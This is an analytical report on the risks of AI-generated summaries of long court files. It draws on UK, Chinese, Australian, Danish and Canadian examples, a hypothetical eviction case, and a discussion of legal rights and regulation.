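The Crown Court, which tries serious criminal cases, had a backlog of 80,200 cases at the end of December 2025, according to Computer Weekly's *Lammy announces AI legal assistants for Crown Courts at London Tech Week* (2026). In June 2026 ministers announced two kinds of AI tool to reduce the backlog. The UK government's *AI tech ambition to deliver smarter justice for victims* describes "AI legal assistants" that will help legal professionals with routine casework, including research and case analysis. A separate tool for judges will identify cases that are ready for trial and group similar hearings together.

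Press coverage blurred this distinction. Scottish Legal News ran the story under the headline *Judges to test AI assistants in bid to speed up Crown Court cases*, and reported that officials see the assistants as digital paralegals that summarise documents, research precedents and manage case files. The distinction matters because the scheduling tool would probably only waste a hearing date if it wrongly listed a case as ready, while an assistant that summarises the evidence could leave out something that matters to the verdict.

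The government has not said how long the files will be or which model will read them. It will first test the assistants in controlled settings to make sure they meet "the high bar required by judges and lawyers", but it has not said what error rate would meet that bar.

Judges have had access to Microsoft's Copilot Chat, a general-purpose AI tool, since April 2025, according to *Artificial intelligence & justice* (Sargeant, 2026), a review for the Nuffield Foundation, a British research charity. In a published decision in September 2025, a tax tribunal judge disclosed using Copilot to summarise the parties' documents but not to evaluate the case. No judge in England and Wales had previously disclosed such use in a decision.

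Lord Justice Birss, the lead judge for AI, uses Copilot to look for inconsistencies in draft judgments. This is one of the safer ways to use a model on a long text, because the judge wrote the draft and can quickly dismiss false alarms. If the model misses an inconsistency, he is no worse off than if he had not used it, provided he still rereads the draft.

Eastern Eye's *Experts raise concerns over AI use in immigration tribunals* reports that immigration judges have been trained on a restricted version of Copilot and have official approval to use it to prepare hearings and write decisions. This version can produce case outlines and summaries but cannot analyse evidence. The tribunals face a record 104,400 asylum appeals, nearly double the number a year earlier.

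The same tribunals are also piloting Justice Transcribe, which turns speech at hearings into notes. The Justice AI Unit, part of the Ministry of Justice, reports less administrative work and faster preparation of decisions but gives no error rate. Transcription errors can carry over into summaries, because a model that summarises a transcript has no access to what the witness said.

In October 2026 the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary promised, in its *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, that AI would support judicial decisions without replacing them and would be subject to "robust testing". Publishing the test results, along with the length of the files, would fill much of the gap in what is known about AI's accuracy on long files.

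### Shenzhen

Courts in Shenzhen, China, were the first in the world to routinely use language models to draft judicial reasoning in almost all types of civil case. Liu and Li studied these courts in 2024, and Sargeant summarises their findings. The judge first reaches a provisional decision, the model drafts reasons for it, and the judge revises the draft.

Judges found the system most useful for moderately complex cases. They already had good templates for simple cases, and one judge told the researchers that for very complex ones "AI is not yet smart enough at this point". Complex cases are often long, so the system may have done worse on long files, but the difficulty could equally have been the law. The system still produced fabrications, even though it was fine-tuned and used retrieval to limit it to known legal references.

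Liu and Li also warn of "echoes of bias", in which the draft selectively supports the judge's first view. Suppose a judge overlooks a letter in which the creditor extended the deadline for a loan, and provisionally finds the borrower in default. A draft written to justify this finding is unlikely to mention the letter. The judge might have noticed it if they had written the reasons from scratch.

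Sargeant's account gives neither the length of the Shenzhen files nor an error rate, and *ChJGBench*, the nearest published test, used only short inputs.

### Summaries of asylum interviews

The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) covers officials rather than judges, but a tribunal might want a model to do a similar task. An official who decides an asylum claim has to read the transcript of the applicant's interview, which can run to 50 pages or more. At 300 words a page, 50 pages is about 20,000 tokens, slightly less than the median Supreme Court case discussed earlier. The Home Office gave officials AI-generated summaries of these transcripts in two eight-week trials between May and October 2024.

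Technical specialists checked every summary before use and removed the 9% that were inaccurate or incomplete. Officials who received the remaining summaries took 23 minutes (32%) less on average to review a transcript than a comparison group, which implies that a review took about 72 minutes without a summary and 49 with one. Officials therefore still spent a good deal of time on the transcript and might have noticed some of the errors that the specialists missed.

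The Home Office concludes that the tool made no difference to the quality of decisions, since reviewers upheld a similar share of sampled decisions in both groups. But the specialists had already removed the summaries they found faulty, so the trial shows that officials decide about as well with checked summaries as without them. It gives little evidence of what happens when officials receive a faulty one. The 23-minute saving also does not appear to include the specialists' time.

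The 9% figure also combines wrong statements with missing ones, and the Home Office does not break it down by transcript length. The summaries gave no references to the transcript, so officials could not easily check a statement against its source. Six of the 26 survey respondents were not fully confident in the summaries. The unnamed model dates from 2024 at the latest, so a current one would probably make fewer errors.

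The table lists what official pages and Sargeant's review report about each system.

| System | What it reads | Length of input | Published accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crown Court legal assistants (planned) | Case material, legal sources | Not stated | None |
| Copilot for judges in England and Wales | Parties' documents, draft judgments | Not stated | None |
| Justice Transcribe in immigration tribunals | Speech at hearings | Not stated | None |
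| Shenzhen's drafting system | Civil cases | Not stated | None |
| Home Office summaries | Asylum interview transcripts | Sometimes 50 pages or more | 9% of summaries rejected |

### How few tools have a public evaluation

Sargeant looked for every AI tool in or close to the UK justice system and found 45. Seven had a public evaluation, one evaluation was in progress, and 37 had none. Of the 27 tools already in live use, 22 had none. Governments ran three of the seven evaluations, academics ran three, and a vendor paid for one.

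The 45 tools include chatbots for the public, scheduling software and transcription, so the total does not show how many tools for summarising long files have been tested. Sargeant points out that a tool without a public evaluation may have had a private one. But a private evaluation does not help a litigant who wants to know whether to trust a summary of their case.

Only one tool used in the courts had a published evaluation, a 2020 report on technology-assisted review. This software, which is not a language model, sorts documents by relevance when the parties disclose evidence to each other. About 85% of the lawyers who responded said that it had not saved costs, and about 42% said that it had made disclosure less accurate. The respondents chose to take part, so unhappy users may be over-represented.

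The closest evaluation of Copilot comes from the UK's Department for Business and Trade, which tested a version for office software on its staff in late 2024. Staff saved time on many tasks, including 0.8 hours when summarising research, but the department found no evidence that this made it more productive overall. Staff in legal and policy roles found Copilot less suitable for their core work. Of the staff asked whether they had come across fabrications, 22% said yes and 43% said no. These figures reflect only the errors that people noticed, so they are a poor guide to the total number.

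### Public reactions to AI-summarised bundles

Sargeant also reports evidence that people think a hearing is less fair when AI summarises the bundle, the set of documents that the parties and the tribunal use. The evidence comes from a survey experiment, not real hearings.

Joe Tomlinson, a professor of administrative law at King's College London, and colleagues published two experiments in 2025. They recruited people to match the make-up of the UK population and randomly assigned them to read about a tribunal that decides benefit appeals, either with its existing process or with AI assistance added. In one experiment, with 1,186 people, the AI summarised the bundle. In the other, with 1,242, it recorded and summarised the hearing.

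| Respondents who agreed that the process | Existing process | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Let the judge make an informed decision (bundle; strongly agreed) | 33.3% | 7.5% |
| Ensured fairness (bundle) | 57.9% | 21.7% |
| Let the judge make an informed decision (hearing) | 30.4% | 19.0% |
| Ensured fairness (hearing) | 23.3% | 14.5% |

Readers were assigned descriptions at random, so the AI must have caused the difference within each row. Comparing rows is harder because the existing process scored 57.9% for fairness in one experiment and 23.3% in the other. This suggests that the two figures count different answers, perhaps "agree" and "strongly agree" together in one case and only "strongly agree" in the other.

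The respondents had no case before the tribunal and had never seen one of its AI summaries. Their answers show that people distrust the idea, but someone whose appeal had waited a year might feel differently. The experiment does not test accuracy, and the same people might object even to a perfect summary, since many saw the AI as a shortcut that did not fit the role of a judge.

Participants in the British experiments may have objected to the judge delegating the reading more than to the AI. A survey of 2,246 people in Kenya found no significant difference in how legitimate they considered decisions that drew on legal analysis from a human law clerk and decisions that drew on analysis from an AI one. The British experiments had no group that read about a human assistant summarising the bundle. Adding one would show whether people want the judge to read everything personally or would accept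 help from a person but not from a machine.

### The 7,627 documents in *Jahani v Qiu*

An Australian case from 2026 shows what is needed to check summaries on a large scale. *Federal Court rules on cost impacts of AI use* (Carolino, 2026) describes *Jahani v Qiu*, which arose from the collapse of a property group with more than 30 developments. The plaintiffs allege that the group released and used buyers' deposits, and that more than $288 million of these remained unpaid when it entered administration.

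Much of the evidence was in about 7,627 documents. Section 50 of Australia's Evidence Act lets a party prove the contents of a large set of documents with a summary, and both sides agreed that a summary was better than filing them all. The plaintiffs used generative AI to extract information from the documents, and their solicitors then reviewed and corrected the results by hand.

The plaintiffs served the summaries on 11 August and an updated version, with the underlying documents, on 14 August. The defendants spot-checked them and found errors. The plaintiffs acknowledged the errors but disputed that they mattered. With the final hearing due to start on 28 September, the defendants argued that they could not verify the summaries and prepare for trial at the same time. The court moved the hearing to 1 February 2027.

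The defendants had 45 days between receiving the documents and the planned hearing. If checking one summary took two minutes, checking all of them would take one person about 254 hours, or more than six weeks of full-time work. Sampling is quicker but misses some errors. If the defendants had checked 300 summaries at random and found no mistakes, they could have been 95% confident that the error rate was below about 1%, but up to 76 summaries could still have been faulty.

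Carolino gives no error rate, because it does not report how many errors the defendants found or how many summaries they checked. It also provides little evidence about the effect of length itself, since most of the difficulty came from the number of documents, as in the counting tests described earlier. A manual review had also missed the errors.

The court ordered the plaintiffs to pay the costs wasted by the postponement, mainly because they were late to disclose how large the exercise had become. It did not penalise them for using AI. The defendants had relied on the court's practice note on generative AI, which warns that inaccurate AI-generated material may lead to costs orders. Justice Cheeseman held that the note gave no separate basis for a costs order in this case. She saw nothing wrong with using AI responsibly for a mechanical task of this size, and suggested that the defendants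 could use similar tools for their own review, as long as they checked the results against the documents.

That would help the defendants if their tool made different mistakes from the plaintiffs'. Two similar models may misread the same contract in the same way, and then neither side would notice.

### Longer filings

AI may also be making case files longer. *120 sidor om en trasig bil* ("120 pages about a broken car"; Colliander, 2026) reports complaints from Danish judges about lawyers' written claims. Jacob Waage, who heads the district court in Frederiksberg, says a small dispute over something like a defective car should need three or four pages. These documents can now run to 120 pages, with long accounts of earlier judgments, references to the EU's Court of Justice and discussions of human rights.

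Johann Herzog, an appeal judge and board member of the Danish judges' association, sees the same trend in every Danish court. Neither judge can prove that AI is the cause, but Herzog thinks it is a likely one because law firms are investing heavily in AI tools. Waage has seen some filings that clearly involved AI, because the sender forgot to delete the chatbot's opening words to the user. This happens most often when people represent themselves, but he has also seen it from lawyers. The head of the Austrian judges' association describes filings of 400 pages.

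The longer a filing is, the more time a summary could save a judge, but the summary could also omit an issue the court must decide. A 120-page document has about 56,000 tokens at 350 English words a page, which fits easily in a current context window, and a judge would save hours by reading four pages instead. Herzog explains that a court must generally rule on every legal issue the parties raise, so a summary that left out a weak argument on page 90 could cause the court to overlook one. Omission was the most common error in the tests on long records.

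A summary saves only reading time. More issues still mean more preparation and longer hearings, and Herzog says a hearing that used to take a day may now take a day and a half. Lawyers who expect a court to summarise their filings also have less reason to keep them short.

Page limits would deal with the problem more directly and without introducing reading errors. Denmark's Supreme Court already recommends no more than 10 to 20 pages, but the lower courts have no such guidance. Judges have discussed following the Supreme Court's example. However, a limit could hurt a party with a complicated case.

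AI may also increase the number of cases, a possibility Tomlinson and Meers (2026) discuss in *Will AI Create a Caseload Problem for Justice?* Australia's Fair Work Commission, which handles employment disputes, is adding a question about AI use to its forms. Tomlinson and Meers argue that such reforms should rest on evidence about what is driving demand and how the changes affect trust in the courts. The Danish courts have little evidence on either question so far, and nobody has measured how much of the growth in filings comes from AI.

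### Human accuracy on long files

The argument for using AI on long files starts with court backlogs. Danish civil cases that went to a main hearing took more than 23 months on average in the first half of 2025. The Lady Chief Justice, who heads the judiciary in England and Wales, sees "enormous opportunities" for AI to take over routine work, according to the Law Gazette, but her examples are about scheduling trials, not reading evidence.

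Human readers also make mistakes, and probably more of them when they are tired or rushed. The Home Office says its officials have a high cognitive load. A fair test would therefore compare a model's summary with the work of an official on the third long transcript of the day, not with that of a perfect reader.

Nobody seems to have published the error rate of judges on long case files, however, so it is unclear whether judges or models are more accurate. The nearest evidence comes from the French custody and Italian tax studies described earlier, in which law students did worse than a model on one question and two experts sometimes disagreed about which issues a judgment had decided. Both studies concern single judgments, and neither tested judges, who have years of practice and are helped by lawyers on both sides pointing them to the passages that matter.

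In practice a court would use a model and a person together, because judges are supposed to check what the model produces. Sargeant found no evaluation of a UK deployment that examined whether these checks work. A Czech experiment gives some reason to doubt that they do. In it, 75 lawyers and law students rated two legal documents, both written by people, after the researchers had labelled one of them as AI-generated. The participants gave the document labelled as human a higher mark for correctness, 4.69 out of 5 against 4.21. The researchers had swapped the labels between groups, so the participants' judgment of whether a text was correct depended partly on who they thought had written it.

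Checking AI output can also use up the time saved. When an English police force tried AI-written witness statements, officers had to correct fabrications and disjointed accounts, and the tool did not shorten calls or reports.

In the Home Office pilot, specialists checked every AI summary against the transcript, but they did not check the notes of the officials in the comparison group, who worked through 95 cases without the tool. Checking those notes for errors and missing facts would have given a figure for human accuracy to compare with the 9%.

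## How a reading error can become a wrong decision

Courts expect judges to catch a model's mistakes before they affect a ruling. False statements are easier to catch than omissions, and an omission in a summary can carry over into a ruling without anyone being obviously careless.

### One email in an eviction file

Suppose a landlord sues Ana Reis for €4,200 in unpaid rent and asks the court to evict her. The file has 240 pages of rent ledgers, repair reports and correspondence. That is about 96,000 tokens, which fits easily in the context window of a current model. Reis has no lawyer. Nine days before the judge decides the case without a hearing, she sends the court an 11-page letter about the damp in her flat, her son's asthma and her quarrels with the letting agent. On page 8 she mentions that she has borrowed the money from her sister and paid. She attaches the agent's reply: "Received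 with thanks. We will drop the claim."

The court's model produces a two-page summary, which describes her letter as a complaint about damp, her son's health and the agent. That description is accurate but incomplete. The judge checks several of the summary's dates and amounts against the file, and all are correct. A letter about damp seems to have little to do with unpaid rent, so the judge doesn't open it. The judge rules that Reis owes €4,200 and has offered no defence, and gives her 28 days to leave.

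The landlord's lawyer could still correct the mistake by telling the court about the payment, but the agent sent the email only to Reis. Reis could appeal, though she may assume that the judge read the email and was not persuaded. She has to realise that the judge probably never saw it, then find the right form and pay the fee before the deadline. An appeal judge who opens the email can then correct the error in minutes, but one who works from a similar summary may miss it again.

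A fabrication is easier to discover than an omission. According to The Canadian Press' *Quebec courts say generative AI cannot replace judges’ reasoning* (2026), La Presse reported in March 2026 that a Quebec judgment cited case law that did not exist, raising the possibility that the judge had used generative AI. Anyone who had the judgment could look up the cases, but only someone who already knew about the agent's email could notice that it was missing from the ruling against Reis.

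### The arithmetic of ten facts

Many rulings depend on more than one fact. Suppose a case has ten decisive facts and a model includes each one in its summary with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that the summary contains all ten is p¹⁰. If p is 0.95, this is about 0.60, so about two summaries in five omit at least one decisive fact. If p is 0.99, it is about 0.90. For 99% of summaries to be complete, p would have to be about 0.999.

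These are not measured rates. The recall figures given earlier for long case records are much lower, but they cover everything an expert chose to include, most of which would not decide a case.

Real errors are also correlated. Models tend to miss facts in the same document together, so a model that overlooks page 8 of Reis's letter misses both the payment and the agent's promise. Models also miss some kinds of fact, such as settlements, far more often than others. Some files are harder to read, which makes models more likely to miss any fact in them.

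Suppose nine files in ten are tidy and one is hard, with the rates below. The average rate for a single fact is still 0.95.

| Files (invented figures) | Share of all files | Chance of capturing each fact | Chance of capturing all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidy | 90% | 0.98 | 82% |
| Hard | 10% | 0.68 | 2% |
| Both together | 100% | 0.95 | 74% |

With this mix, 74% of summaries are complete, compared with 60% in the first calculation. But the hard files account for 64% of the missed facts, and almost every summary of a hard file is missing a decisive fact. A court that measured only the average would get 95% in both examples.

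A second check also helps less when it tends to miss the same facts as the first. Two independent readers who each miss a fact 5% of the time would both miss it once in 400 cases. Running the same model twice offers much less protection, because whatever made the email easy to overlook the first time is still there the second time.

Invented numbers can again illustrate the later steps. Suppose 1,000 tenants each have one decisive document, and the model misses it for 50 of them. If judges catch a fifth of these omissions, and a quarter of the remaining 40 tenants appeal successfully, 30 people wrongly lose their homes. With a capture rate of 99% instead of 95%, the number would be six. If the capture rate stayed at 95% but judges caught twice as many omissions, it would be about 22. A court would therefore prevent more wrong rulings with a better reading tool than with moderately better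 checking, unless it can make the checking very good.

### Litigants without lawyers

Hard files probably come disproportionately from people who represent themselves. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (Lou and Shin, 2026) compiles US evidence on this group. At least one party had no lawyer in 27% of federal civil cases between 2000 and 2019, and in about three-quarters of the 20 million civil cases that state courts receive each year. In New York eviction proceedings in 2013, 98% of tenants had no lawyer. New York City has since funded lawyers for many tenants, so that figure is probably lower now.

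Lou and Shin cite a survey in which federal chief judges and court clerks reported that these litigants' filings often omit material information or bury the key facts in a hard-to-follow narrative. They also describe an experiment in which lay people and lawyers drafted claims from the same facts on a mock court website. The lay drafters were worse at reporting the legally important details. Retired judges, who did not know who had written each claim, rated the lay claims lower overall, though there were exceptions in both directions.

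Lou and Shin then tested how padding affects models' answers to legal questions. They took 100 multiple-choice questions from LEXam, a benchmark built from law school exams, and placed 10 or 30 sentences about beautiful scenery before and after each one. In another version, they put two such sentences between every sentence of the question. Accuracy generally fell in three small OpenAI models (GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-4o mini), and the models' ranking changed.

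This is weak evidence about court files. With 100 questions, each score has a margin of error of up to ten points. The models are old and small, and a case file contains far more than a few dozen sentences. The experiment also imitates a litigant asking a model for help, and a court summarising the litigant's filings may give its model clearer instructions. But Lou and Shin point out that scenery is a best case, because nobody would mistake it for a relevant fact. Damp is a much stronger distraction in an eviction case, because in some places a tenant can use it as a defence.

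Having a lawyer also affects which errors get corrected. If a summary left out two months of Reis's arrears, the landlord's lawyer would probably notice that the ruling awarded too little and ask the court to correct it. Reis has no lawyer to catch omissions that hurt her. So even if a model's omissions hurt both sides equally often, the uncorrected ones would mostly hurt the side without a lawyer. Lou and Shin similarly argue that people who use models themselves are the most likely to prompt an error and the least able to detect it.

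### The rights at stake

The law already protects people like Reis in several ways, although the details vary by country.

**The right to be heard.** In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), livestock agencies complained that the US Secretary of Agriculture had fixed their maximum fees without hearing or reading any of the evidence. The Supreme Court held that, if this was true, they had not received the full hearing that the statute required: "The one who decides must hear." But the Court accepted that subordinates could sift and analyse the evidence as long as the person deciding considered it, so *Morgan* does not rule out working from summaries. The case concerned an official rather than a judge, and it does not settle the difficult question in Reis's case of whether a judge who has read one line about a letter has considered it.

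**The right to a reasoned decision.** The leading European case on this right is also about an eviction. In *Ruiz Torija v. Spain* (1994), a landlord sued to end a lease because the tenant had installed gaming machines on the premises. The tenant argued, among other things, that the landlord had sued too late. An appeal court ordered the eviction without mentioning this argument, and the European Court of Human Rights found a violation of the right to a fair trial. Courts do not have to answer every argument in detail, but this one could have decided the case, and without an answer it was impossible to tell whether the appeal court had rejected or overlooked it. Reis could make the same complaint about her payment.

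**The right to appeal.** European human rights law guarantees an appeal only in criminal cases, so whether a tenant has one depends on national law. A person who can appeal needs to know the court's reasons in order to do so. In *Hadjianastassiou v. Greece* (1992), a military court convicted an air force officer of disclosing secrets. He had five days to appeal on points of law but received the full record weeks later, and the higher court dismissed his appeal as too vague. The European Court of Human Rights found that this had violated his right to a fair trial. Reis, by contrast, receives the reasons in time, but nothing in them shows that the judge never saw the email.

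### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act treats a system as high-risk if its provider intends it to help judges research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a set of facts. A tool that summarises evidence for a judge appears to fit this definition. Purely administrative tools, such as software that removes names from published judgments, do not count.

A provider can still argue that its tool is exempt. The Act lets a provider treat a listed system as not high-risk if it poses no significant risk and, for example, only prepares material for a person's assessment. The recitals, which explain the Act's purpose, give indexing, searching and text processing for file handling as examples. A vendor could describe a summary as text processing. That argument seems weak, though not absurd, for a summary of evidence, because the summary affects which documents the judge opens. The provider itself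 assesses whether its tool is exempt and has to document that assessment.

If the system is high-risk, its provider must test it against metrics and thresholds that suit its intended purpose. The system must be appropriately accurate, and its instructions must state its level of accuracy and any foreseeable circumstances that could affect it. The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

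The Act doesn't mention document length. A court that buys such a tool could argue that the duties still cover it, because case files are part of the tool's intended purpose and many experiments have shown that accuracy can fall as the input grows. If that argument succeeded, a vendor who had tested a tool only on five-page documents would have to warn that longer files might produce more errors, though the Act doesn't explicitly require the vendor to test longer files.

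These duties do not apply yet. They were originally due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU's "Digital Omnibus" amendments move the date for this category to 2 December 2027.

The makers of general-purpose assistants may not intend them for judicial work. Under the Act, an organisation that changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. A ministry that tells judges to summarise evidence with a general-purpose assistant might therefore have to do the testing itself.

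### The Canadian guidelines

The Canadian Judicial Council, which oversees Canada's federally appointed judges, published the second edition of its AI guidelines on 20 October 2026, according to *Canadian Judicial Council releases AI and digital evidence guidelines* (Mach, 2026). The first edition mainly warned judges about risks, and the Council called it "aspirational and advisory" (Canadian Judicial Council, 2024). Even so, eleven courts said that its principles shape their judges' approach to generative AI, according to Canadian Lawyer's *How Canada’s courts are regulating, using, and evaluating generative AI*. The second edition encourages judges to use AI within limits, and its appendix gives examples of appropriate, high-risk and inappropriate uses.

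Under the new edition, a judge usually does not have to disclose using an AI tool, just as with a law clerk or a spelling checker. Courts as institutions have to be more open, and should be ready to explain how they evaluated their systems. In Canada, Reis might therefore be able to find out which tools the court uses without learning that one of them summarised her letter. The passage on evaluation that Mach quotes sets no standard for the tests, so a court could comply by explaining that it had tried its tool on short questions.

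Courts may well choose short tests for themselves. In the Superior Court of Québec's *Artificial Intelligence Pilot Project* (2026), 22 judges used nine specialised assistants for 98 days, mainly to revise and translate text and to find provisions. The court tested the assistants with 90 invented questions. Writing and translation scored between 9.3 and 9.8 out of 10, and legal research between 7.8 and 9.0. The court also found one fabrication, from the assistant that checks citations. Judges pasted in excerpts by hand, so short questions were a reasonable test of the planned uses. But the judges also found unplanned uses, such as producing summary tables with references, which the published scores do not cover.

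Partway through the pilot, an update to the Microsoft platform changed how the assistants behaved, and the team had to retest everything. An accuracy figure for long files would also become outdated whenever the vendor changed the model.

### Quebec's "strictly descriptive" summaries

Quebec's four levels of court went further and addressed summaries directly in their joint guidelines of 31 August 2026, the *Lignes directrices sur l’utilisation de l’intelligence artificielle générative par les juges*. The guidelines allow a judge to use AI for a "strictly descriptive" summary of testimony, a document or a sequence of facts. The tool may report who said what and in what order, so that the judge can verify it at the source. Only the judge may decide what is relevant, decisive or credible.

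Toronto lawyer Dmitry Shniger considers this distinction unworkable, according to Canadian Lawyer's *Quebec's judicial AI guidelines tell judges only what not to do* (2026). He objects that it rules out what he thinks AI does best, which is pointing out inconsistencies. He would like guidance that shows judges how to use the tools properly instead of a list of prohibitions.

The distinction can also be too permissive. A summary of an 11-page letter has to leave out most of it, and choosing what to leave out means deciding what matters. Every word in the summary of Reis's letter was descriptive and verifiable, but the model's choice to keep the damp and drop the payment was still a judgment about relevance. The judge could not have detected that judgment by checking the words in the summary. A summary that had to list every document and every claim of fact could pass the Quebec test more easily,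 but it would be much longer and save less time.

Quebec's other conditions prevent most such summaries. Judges may not give a tool confidential or identifiable information, which would exclude the details of Reis's family. They should not upload the parties' documents without checking them first, because the documents may contain hidden instructions that manipulate the model. The courts also say that none of them has an approved AI tool yet, and advise judges not to use AI when in doubt.

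The guidelines require any tool meant to assist judges to be "rigorously evaluated", but they do not define this or mention the length of documents. So none of the provisions discussed here, European or Canadian, expressly requires a test on files as long as those a court handles. Quebec currently avoids the risk mostly by discouraging the use of such tools. If its courts later approve one, how to test it will become a much more pressing question.

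### Whether a judge would notice

All these rules rely on human review. Quebec's courts require judges to verify all generated content independently against the recording, transcript or original document, and acknowledge that this work can cancel out the time saved. Checking the generated content also does little for Reis, because the missing email is not in it.

People also tend to look less carefully where a machine has raised no alarm. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this with students in a simulated cockpit. Some students had only the instrument gauges, while others also had a computer that prompted them when something needed attention. For a few events the computer gave no prompt, although the gauges showed the problem plainly. Students without the computer responded to 97% of these events, and those with it to 59%.

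Unlike students watching gauges, judges have a professional duty to read the evidence, but they also have heavier workloads and much longer documents. Nobody seems to have run the equivalent experiment with judges, though it would be simple. One group would decide a case from the file alone, and another from the file and a summary that omits one decisive document. The difference in how often the two groups found that document would show how much a summary reduces judges' own reading.

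Judges' own accounts cannot replace such a test, because a judge cannot report the effect of a document they never saw. After the Quebec pilot, no judge reported that AI had influenced a decision. That may well be right for translation and text editing, but Reis's judge would sincerely give the same answer.

The Quebec guidelines include an optional checklist for judges, with a question about whether they formed their own analysis before consulting the tool. Doing so is a good defence against anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first view one encounters. But when the tool summarises a case file, judges have to read the file first to form their own analysis, and they then have less need for the summary.

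An easier safeguard would be to send the summary to both parties before the ruling. Reis would be far more likely to notice that a two-page summary left out her payment than to infer from a ruling that the judge had never seen it. She would still have to understand why the omission mattered, and the court would have to disclose the summary, which the Canadian guidelines do not usually expect of a judge. A judge could also always read each party's latest filing in full, or ask Reis at a hearing whether she had paid anything.

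### Is summarising low-risk?

Many people consider summarising one of the safer uses of AI in court because the judge still makes the decision. Lord Sumption, a retired justice of the UK Supreme Court, says machines should never replace judges but thinks AI can be invaluable for navigating large amounts of material, particularly in complex fraud cases (Scottish Legal News' *Lord Sumption warns AI should never replace human judges*). He adds that someone must check the output for "nuance, context and moral sensitivity" as well as accuracy.

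The comparison with law clerks supports this view. Judges have long relied on clerks' memos, and clerks overlook documents too. Even without AI, a judge with two days to review 5,000 pages doesn't read them all, and an AI summary might be better than the hurried, selective reading it replaces.

A clerk who has read the file can answer questions about it, including whether the tenant has paid. A model can also answer that question, but only if the judge thinks to ask it. When hundreds of judges use the same model, they are all likely to miss the kinds of documents it tends to overlook. Much official attention has gone to other dangers. According to Slaw's *Canadian Courts and Generative AI*, about a dozen Canadian court notices cover litigants' use of AI, and courts worry about fake cases, deepfake evidence and AI taking over the judge's role. Summaries have begun to receive attention too.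 A week after the Canadian Judicial Council released its new guidelines, Salyzyn (2026) devoted a column, *Summarize This?*, to one feature of them.

The disagreement depends largely on whether judges read the summary before the documents or instead of them. A judge who uses a summary to find the important documents and then reads them may miss only what the summary didn't point to, but if the judge reads only the summary of some documents, any error in it could affect the decision.

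Whether a reading error leads to a wrong decision also depends on who else knows the file. In Sumption's example of a complex fraud case, lawyers on both sides have usually spent months with the documents and will object if the judge overlooks their best evidence. The same tool is much more dangerous in Reis's case, where the only person who knows about the email is a tenant who thinks the judge has already read it.
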